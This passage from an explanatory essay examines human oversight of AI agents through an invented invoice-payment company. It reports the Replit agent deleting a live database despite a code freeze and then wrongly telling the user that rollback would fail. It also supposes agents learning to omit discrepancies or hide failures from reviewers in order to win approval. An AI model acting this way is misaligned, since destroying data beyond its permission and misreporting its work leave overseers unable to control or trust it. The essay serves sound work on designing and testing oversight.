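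The participants were 14 technically trained people at one company, working with agents that are now old. Newer agents probably follow corrections better, but an invoice supervisor would have less technical knowledge and wouldn't know the right answer in advance. AGDebugger also delivers an edited message as if the original agent had sent it. A company that answers to auditors would need the trace to show that a person wrote the edit.

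### An instruction that did not bind

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build programs by describing what they want. Fortune (2025), relying mostly on Lemkin's own posts, reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented changes to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

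Lemkin asked the agent about recovery, and it replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He later recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own documentation described rollback as reversing database changes. The same passage referred to the "development environment", so a reader might still have been unsure whether it covered a live database.

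The freeze failed because it depended on the agent's compliance, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode for planning without touching the code. Separating the databases is the most important change because it works however the agent interprets an instruction.

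The recovery was in doubt because Lemkin had asked the system that caused the damage whether anyone could repair it. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. A company could go further and practise a full restoration before it gives agents access to its live records, so that staff know what the backup contains and how long it takes to restore.

Developers may also be able to make models more compliant. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the document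 should guide model development from 2027 onward.

A model that accepts shutdown is clearly better than one that resists. But the requirement to accept shutdown applies only to the model, and a workflow also contains queues, scheduled payments and perhaps agents from other developers. Even if all five invoice agents halted at once, the payments on hold would still go out unless the payment software cancelled them.

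### Whether experienced users monitor more

People may not interrupt an agent even when they can. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code looked at how users' habits change with experience. It counted *turns*, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
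| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can approve less and still oversee the work, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

That may well be true of some users, but other explanations also fit the figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the software's default settings pushed new users towards approving actions one by one. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged nearly five a day.

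Users' reasons for interrupting would be more informative, but Anthropic had to infer them by having Claude read the sessions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Correcting a mistake suggests that the user was paying attention, unlike losing patience with a slow agent. The published breakdown combines all users, so it doesn't show which kind of interruption became more common with experience.

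The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. Most of those turns may have needed no help, so the figure doesn't prove neglect. To tell whether users are monitoring the agent or letting it run out of habit, researchers would need to know how many turns contained a fault and how often users interrupted those turns in time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions could reflect better work by the agent or less attention from staff. A rise would also be ambiguous, because it could come from closer monitoring or worse work.

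A person's chance to interrupt also depends on how long a turn lasts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a person who has turned off approvals can interrupt a turn that short only by watching it as it happens. In January 2026, when the longest turns peaked, one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch that closely throughout. Software developers can usually test the result and reject it before release, but the invoice supervisor can check and reject a result only if there is a hold.

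### When the agent asks

An agent can also stop and ask a question. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Asking lets a person guide the agent before it acts on a guess, and the person only has to answer the question instead of searching a trace for the problem.

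The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action, so the agent's questions aren't mainly a safety check. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

An agent also has no reason to ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, such as accepting the invoice fraudster's new bank details. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people also appeared to be less involved in harder tasks. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper limits.

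With several agents, someone has to decide where each question goes. If the matching agent asks whether a missing delivery record matters, the orchestrator may answer before the supervisor sees the question. The company could let the orchestrator answer questions that written policy covers and send the rest to a person. The software should hold every step that depends on the answer until it arrives. Otherwise the payments agent may release the money before the supervisor has answered.

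### When another agent does the steering

A person can't watch 2,400 actions a day, so one option is to have another agent do it. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to correct *goal drift*, in which an agent's immediate task displaces the overall goal. For instance, a search agent may keep looking up a film after it has found the actress it needed. In a team, a checking agent may repeatedly reject correct answers because its job is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt.

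Their steering agent first makes a quick estimate of whether intervening now would affect the outcome. It does this by comparing the probabilities that its language model assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

priority = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

A threshold set by the operator determines how readily it intervenes:

odds of intervening = odds of the priority / odds of the threshold,

where the odds of *x* are *x* / (1 − *x*). With a priority of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the odds are 4 to 1, so it intervenes 80% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers this to 50%. When it does intervene, the model reasons at more length and writes a correction. In a team, it can add a note to a message passing between two agents, or reject the message and have the sender try again.

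Shen and colleagues trained the model by returning to points in earlier runs, trying several corrections at each one, and comparing the final scores with those the agents reached when left uncorrected. They trained it to prioritize points where a correction changed the score a lot, in either direction, and to favor corrections that raised the score.

They tested the result on a team of five agents that answered search questions, and scored out of 100 how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

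| Supervision of the team | Average score | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained model, steering at every handover | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained model, steering at every handover | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the agents' work. After training, it raised the score by 5.34 points, mainly through gains on questions that required several pieces of evidence. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team did worse with the trained supervisor than with no supervisor.

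The experiment used small models on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well automated steering would work in an office. It does suggest that a company adding a supervising agent shouldn't assume that more supervision is better. The same caution may apply to people who constantly interrupt agents, although the experiment didn't include any.

A higher score also doesn't mean that a person has more control. In this design, people choose the goal, the threshold and the kinds of correction that the steering agent may make. The threshold lets them easily adjust how often the agent intervenes, but what it steers towards depends on the goal they state and on what earned a high score in training.

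This could go wrong in an invoice workflow. Suppose the company trains a steering agent to get invoices paid on time. The matching agent rejects nine invoices because it can't find their delivery records. The steering agent treats it like the overcautious checker in the search experiments and tells it to accept an email as proof of delivery. More invoices are then paid on time, but the company has lost its protection against paying for goods that never arrived.

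Wood distinguishes between carrying out a decision and taking it over. If a person has decided that no invoice may go out without a delivery record, a steering agent that catches violations carries out that decision. If the agent may decide when the rule is too strict, the company has handed over part of its payment policy, probably without anyone intending to.

One way to preserve the human decision is to let the steering agent make the workflow more cautious but never less. It could pause a payment, ask for another check or refer a case to the supervisor, but it could not override a refusal, raise a limit or restart a run that a person had stopped. The payment software would enforce these restrictions. This would lose some of the benefit, because some checkers are overcautious and honest suppliers would have to wait while a person dealt with them.

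The supervisor would also have to oversee the steering agent. If it intervened in a quarter of the day's 2,400 actions, the supervisor would have 600 interventions to review, far too many to read. The supervisor could read a random sample, look for suppliers whose invoices were paused repeatedly, and occasionally run a few invoices without the steering agent to see whether it was helping. All of these checks require the supervisor to recognize good invoice work without being told by an agent.

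## Keeping the people in charge skilled, authorised and responsible

People usually learn to recognise good invoice work by processing invoices. In the invented company, the agents now do almost all of this work, so the supervisor is getting out of practice and the next one may never have matched an invoice to a delivery by hand. Even a skilled supervisor may hesitate to stop the agents if the company punishes delays.

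### The ironies of automation

The problem is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers had often automated the work because they considered people unreliable, then left operators with the tasks that the designers couldn't automate.

Operators usually have to take over because the plant is behaving abnormally, so taking over requires more skill than running it on an ordinary day. An experienced operator can move the process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months only monitoring the plant may perform like a beginner when they have to take over.

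Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The invented company may also be relying on skills gained from manual work if its first supervisor used to be an accounts clerk.

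Even highly motivated people also can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

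In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The loss most likely occurred because people had gone from actively working out what to do to passively receiving information.

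*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore explored intermediate arrangements, in which the person and the computer share a task. The invoice supervisor's role is one of these, because before seeing the agents' recommendation they choose whether to pay, pay in part or wait. That should keep them more alert than watching a screen would, but only for the invoices that reach them.

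### Two studies of doctors

The most direct studies of whether modern AI causes a similar loss of skill have been in colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, whether doctors used it depended on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

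The drop of six percentage points is large, but the study was not a randomised experiment, and other things changed at the same time. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a lower rate would be odd if AI aids detection and only the doctors' unaided skill had changed.

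Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
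| Experienced doctors, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Experienced doctors, later, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| When the later test took place | While they used AI on other days | After AI had been taken away |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors detected polyps in 31.9% of patients before they used AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. The rates before and after AI use did not differ significantly once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

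Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having AI and recover once it is gone. The invoice supervisor would have less chance to recover, because the agents are there every day.

Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is closer to what a supervisor of agents does. The doctors still held the camera and examined every patient themselves, whereas a supervisor never sees most of the invoices and so has more opportunity to lose the skill. How much they would lose is unknown.

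### A study of programmers learning with AI

The doctors already had the skill they might lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done through an Anthropic research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked whether people learn a skill at all if AI helps them from the start.

In one experiment, 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

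According to Anthropic's account of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The debugging gap matters for oversight because debugging means finding out what is wrong with code and why.

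The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
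| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked more questions. But it is encouraging that some participants used AI and still learned.

The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study because access to AI was assigned at random. But it is narrower, since it measured what people knew minutes after a short task, not after a year. Those given AI used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an old model, and had to write their own requests. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which need fewer instructions, but they didn't test that.

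For the invoice company, the study is most relevant to the next supervisor. A new employee who starts by approving the agents' work might approve hundreds of payments without learning why a delivery record matters.

Some of Anthropic's own staff had already raised this concern when the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). The study described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that may fade through using it. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to write code alone. Others were relaxed, including one who admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed.

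### How oversight could degrade the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument by claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision needs.

According to this argument, people who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt what they read. As these habits weaken, they rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent or assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan. Because the agents are usually right, the shortcuts usually work, and people have little reason to give them up. They then know less about the state of the work and are less able to step in when a shortcut fails.

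Training the agents may create a second feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions to the models' output. If developers count an approval as a success, a careless approval reinforces whatever the model did.

Suppose that the invoice agents submit 100 payments for approval and ten are faulty. If their summary lists every discrepancy, the supervisor rejects eight of the faulty payments and approves the other 92 payments. If the summary leaves the discrepancies out, the supervisor rejects only two and approves 98. Training on approvals would favour the second summary, although all six extra approvals are mistakes. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval is easier to get than correctness.

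The same thing could happen without any training if the company tried several sets of instructions for its agents and kept the one with the highest approval rate. In a worse case, an agent might learn which records its reviewers never open and leave its failures in those records.

This second loop is a plausible danger, but its effect has not been measured so far. Deployed agents do get feedback from distracted people, however, and even paid graders don't always do their own grading. The opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had AI do the grading.

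### Will the problem solve itself?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* answers three objections, and some of the answers are better than others.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. But agents do differ from search engines, because a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while many other steps are under way. The other evidence against the objection is weaker, consisting largely of people's own reports of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Some evidence also supports the objection. Norwegian doctors kept their skills, and in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, with some learning new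 skills as they did so.

People adapt, but they may do so in ways that make oversight worse. For example, they may respond to an agent that asks for approval too often by approving everything by default. Being able to do more with AI also doesn't mean being able to tell when it has gone wrong.

An Anthropic engineer raised a more radical version of this objection, and thought that people who worry about getting rusty wrongly assume they will return to the old way of coding. That may well be right about writing code, but people who claim to check code still need to understand it.

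The second objection is that better tools and displays will suffice. The reply is that they help, but evaluating an explanation takes the same judgement that people are losing, and no display gives a tired person a break. This is convincing but incomplete, because some tools reduce how much judgement a company needs from people. The invented company's block on unconfirmed bank accounts, for example, works just as well when the supervisor is tired. The best answer to loss of skill may be to rely on human judgement in fewer places and protect it better there.

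The third objection is that people won't need to oversee agents once developers have aligned them, so that they reliably do what people want. There are three replies: nobody has yet shown that developers can do this, people want conflicting things, and ratings from inattentive users would teach agents the wrong lessons. The second is the strongest. Even a perfectly willing agent couldn't know about an unrecorded promise to a supplier, or decide for the company what it owes to small firms.

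The paper also notes that developers are moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems, which weakens the point about ratings. Careless human approvals would then do less damage through training, but human feedback would also do less to correct the models.

### Practice, rotation and breaks

The paper proposes remedies for organisations as well as for designers. Apart from monitoring reviewers and planting errors for them to find, they might look like this in the invented company:

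| Remedy | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Each supervisor processes 20 invoices a week by hand |
| Rotation | Two people supervise in alternate weeks |
| Enforced breaks | Two sessions of two hours instead of one of four |
| Training | Supervisors study past errors, and learn to notice when their own attention is slipping |
| A suitable role | Both supervisors have worked in accounts, and neither gains when a payment goes through |
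| Suitable incentives | The company drops its target for invoices cleared per day |

The supervisor's reviews already fill all 240 minutes of the day, so the practice requires extra paid hours. Twenty invoices at 12 minutes each take four hours. If only the person who isn't supervising that week does them, the company pays for 24 hours a week instead of 20. It also has to pause the timer on held payments during the breaks, or some will go out while nobody is watching.

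There is less evidence than one might expect that practising without AI maintains skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, which is close to a rotation, but their detection rate fell anyway. Either frequent unaided work wasn't enough to prevent the fall, or something other than AI caused it, in which case the study provides little evidence about skill.

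One possible reason is a lack of feedback. Bainbridge stressed that people build working knowledge by learning whether what they did was effective, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, if ever. The invoice supervisor can get feedback much sooner by processing an invoice by hand, comparing the result with the agents' version, and asking the warehouse which is right where they differ. This also catches some of the agents' errors, so the four hours aren't spent only on training.

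The practice has to be unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot, after a stricter warning. This may not be visible in the finished work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) points out that people who use AI to support practice and people who use it to replace practice can produce the same assisted output but have very different skills. The difference seems to show in contests that ban AI and monitor entrants. An accounts department doesn't need that kind of monitoring, but it could hide the agents' results for those 20 invoices until the supervisor has finished.

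Ordinary practice won't prepare anyone for a rare fraud. Bainbridge recommended a short spell of hands-on control in each shift, or a simulator if that was impractical. She also warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The company could replay the false change of bank details in a test copy of its system, then vary it, for example by asking what the supervisor should do if the fraudster answers the phone.

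Skill also affects whether people want the job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. Operators who can no longer take over are left with a job that is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. A company that treats hand-processing as a punishment, or cuts it in busy months, will probably lose the people it most needs.

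### The people around the supervisor

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends at least as much on relations between people as on the relation between one person and the software. It draws on research into how experts work in fields such as radiology and policing, which found that their expertise comes from dealing with others and is not simply knowledge that each of them holds.

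Relations among colleagues suffer first. An AI system that sounds certain gives people less reason to ask for a second opinion, and one that agrees with them may make them less tolerant of criticism. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer there was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but conceded that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their teams collaborated, so the loss isn't inevitable.

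Banks also wants the people who use AI systems to work with the people who build them. The invoice supervisor is likely to be the first to notice that the matching agent ignores notes about damage, but can't change the agent. If reports go into a general support queue, the supervisor may stop sending them. Regular meetings with the systems manager would help more, particularly if the manager occasionally watched the supervisor work.

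The people affected by decisions can also alert the supervisor to mistakes. A supplier knows that a payment is late or an account number is wrong before anyone at the company does. If the correspondence agent answers every complaint, the supervisor loses one of the few sources of information that don't come through the agents. Suppliers should therefore have a person's phone number.

This is a persuasive argument about where knowledge comes from, but Banks doesn't test whether closer relations improve oversight. Closer relations can also do harm, because a supervisor who has been friendly with a supplier for ten years may be slow to suspect its invoices.

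### Who answers for the harm

When the agents pay a thief, people may say that nobody is responsible because nobody could have known what the agents would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a serious version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can, in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly be held responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*.

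The argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. Anyone who gave an agent permission to change bank details could have foreseen that it might sometimes change the wrong ones, even though nobody at the invoice company could have predicted the exact email that would fool the correspondence agent. That is enough for the tracing condition to place responsibility with the decision to grant the permission. Withholding one permission is also easy, even if giving up a whole technology may be unrealistic. A responsibility gap seems more likely when careful people couldn't have foreseen even the general kind of harm, as might happen when several agents interact in a new way.

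The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, in which the wrong person gets the blame. She called it a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of a system that the operator had little power to control. The supervisor who pressed "start" in the invented company is especially vulnerable to this, because their name is on the run and it is easier for the company to blame human error than a badly designed workflow.

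The philosopher Maximilian Kiener turns Matthias's claim around. He argues that harm caused by AI typically leaves us with an abundance of responsibility and not a gap, because many people are responsible at once. The difficulty is how to deal with so many of them in practice. This fits the bank-detail fraud well. Leaving aside the fraudster, who is plainly guilty, at least four parties had some part in it:

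| Who (invented example) | What they could have changed | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The warnings that came with the correspondence agent | Not telling customers that it tends to believe plausible emails |
| Systems manager | The agents' permissions | Letting an email change a bank account |
| Finance director | The supervisor's hours, tools and targets | Expecting one person to follow 2,400 actions a day |
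| Supervisor | Whether the run continued | Very little in this case, but a good deal if they had ignored a warning |

Elish's worry remains even if we accept Kiener's view. When many people share responsibility, each can blame another, and the one with the least power to object may end up with most of the blame. So the company should draw up this table before the agents start work, when nobody has anything to hide yet. The table would also give the finance director a written record of what the supervisor can't be expected to catch.

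Besides blame, responsibility includes duties that can fall to people who did nothing wrong. Somebody has to explain to the supplier what happened, repay what the company owes and change the workflow so that it doesn't happen again.

### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants.

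Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

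Under Article 26, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. A company would therefore break the law if it assigned oversight to an untrained person, even if the system's stop button worked perfectly.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

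Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the invented company probably has none of these duties for its invoice workflow. It could still use the two articles as a checklist, since they cover most of what an overseer needs. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do everything they require at every decision.

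McClune complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply or who the person in the loop should be. She writes that many companies use someone they already had, sometimes a former employee who now works as a contractor supervising the software that replaced them. She also objects that the law requires a person who can override the system, while the AI systems themselves penalise that person. In her example, the model determines what counts as normal correction or frustration, and the user may have no option but to start over. An employer can also penalise an overseer, and neither article expressly protects overseers from a bad appraisal for stopping a system that turned out to be working properly.

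### Who may stop the payments

The invented company can provide that protection itself, and should give it to a named person. The supervisor on duty, Ana Ruiz, may halt the whole payment run at any time, on suspicion alone, without asking anyone first. Her colleague Ben Okafor has the same authority in the weeks when he supervises. When neither is on duty, payments stay on hold.

Under the company's written procedure, a delay will not count against either of them. Any late fees come out of the finance director's budget. After a halt, Ruiz writes one line about what worried her, because a long form would discourage her from stopping the next run. The finance director may overrule her and restart the payments, but must do so under their own name and is then responsible for what the agents pay.

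Some simple arithmetic shows why she needs this protection. Suppose that a halt costs the company €500 in late fees and staff time, and that it would prevent the whole loss if there really were a fraud of €49,000. Halting is worth it whenever

probability of fraud > cost of halting / loss prevented = 500 / 49,000,

which is about 1%. If Ruiz halts the run each time she thinks there is a 2% chance of fraud, and she judges the odds correctly, she will be doing her job well and will find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50. A manager who counted those 49 halts as mistakes would teach her to wait until she was nearly certain, and by then the money would usually have left.

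## Testing whether the control works

Ana Ruiz, the supervisor in the invented company, now has the skill, the hours and the authority to stop a payment run, but the company still doesn't know whether she would notice a reason to stop it. To find out, it has to test her, the agents and the software together.

### Green's case against untested oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 stressed that officials must use their own discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None required anyone to test, before an agency adopted the software, whether people could oversee it. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't oversee such software reliably. In London, for example, police judged a facial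 recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

Green argues that such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. The promise of a human check makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it gives the people who adopted it someone else to blame. Detroit's police chief acknowledged that the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. When officers arrested the wrong man because of a false match, the chief blamed sloppy investigators.

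Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to those who propose human oversight. They should first show by experiment, ideally with the people who will do the overseeing, that it improves decisions, and they should keep monitoring it afterwards. Without that evidence, the public should presume that the oversight doesn't work.

Most of Green's evidence concerns software that makes one prediction about one person, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, so it may not carry over to agents that pay invoices. Some of it is also more hopeful, such as an evaluation that found child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. This variation between workplaces gives a company more reason to test its own. Green also warns that even perfect oversight can't justify a system with an unjust purpose, and a test of Ruiz won't show whether the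 company treats its suppliers fairly.

### What would count as evidence

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In the invoice workflow, that means fewer wrong payments with a supervisor than without one. The company needs to know whether Ruiz notices faults, including those that arise between agents, whether she can act before the money is sent, and whether all five agents follow her changed instructions.

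Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an auditor with a checklist can easily tick off a stop button and a training course without learning whether either works. The alternative is to have people monitor the system for a set period and count the problems they catch. Such tests take money and expertise, their results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Langer et al. suggest using them where a checklist leaves doubt.

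Measuring the agents alone isn't enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%. At 400 invoices a day, that would be about 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second.

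### Planting errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault that someone plants in the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's 1,053 testers took such a test. At the invoice company, the systems manager could add an invoice for 12 laptops when only 10 had arrived. The payment software would block the payment whatever Ruiz decided, and would notify her afterwards that it was a test.

Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Software projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they spot a projected image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less useful, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022)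 in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. An invoice with an odd layout would have the same weakness, because Ruiz might recognise the test without finding the fault. Copying errors the company has really made is safer.

Suppose a reviewer catches 21 of 30 seeded errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate, by Wilson's method, runs from about 52% to 83%. If she caught only 15 of 30 the next month, the drop could still be chance. If she caught 84 of 120, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 61% to 77%.

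Green's burden of proof is a reason to judge the result by the bottom of the interval. If the company wants to be confident that Ruiz catches at least 60% of such errors, 84 out of 120 is enough but 21 out of 30 isn't. At eight minutes each, 120 seeded errors take 16 hours, or four of her working days. She can spare that time before the workflow starts, but not every month.

Planting errors also changes how often reviewers catch errors, which is what the test is meant to measure. People miss things more often when those things are rare, and each planted error makes errors more common. Becker and colleagues had 160 students look for a T or an O among similar letters, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. They then mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told people afterwards where it was. When every extra trial contained the same letter, people got better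 at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. If the company plants only wrong quantities, Ruiz will probably get better at spotting wrong quantities, and her score won't measure how well she spots false bank details.

The timing of seeded errors also matters. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 28 of 71 hidden faults. They resolved 12 of 24 when the task just before had failed visibly, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a mistake makes people alert only briefly. A test that places seeded errors close together would therefore overstate how alert Ruiz usually is.

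Some test errors should be introduced in the messages between agents. The systems manager could delete "5 broken" from the matching agent's message and see whether anyone downstream notices. If Ruiz misses the fault, the manager should then check what was on her screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that detection depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether the person can recognise it. If the software never showed Ruiz the delivery record, training won't help her find it.

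The same method can compare two displays. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to look for 36 errors planted in a paper written by an agent. Everyone received the same faulty paper and code, but only some could question an AI auditor. The company could likewise give two groups of staff the same faulty invoices, showing one group the old approval request and the other the new one.

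### Lost skill or readiness to approve

A supervisor who rejected every invoice would catch every seeded error, so the company also has to count the sound invoices that Ruiz rejects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell errors from sound work and how readily they report an error.

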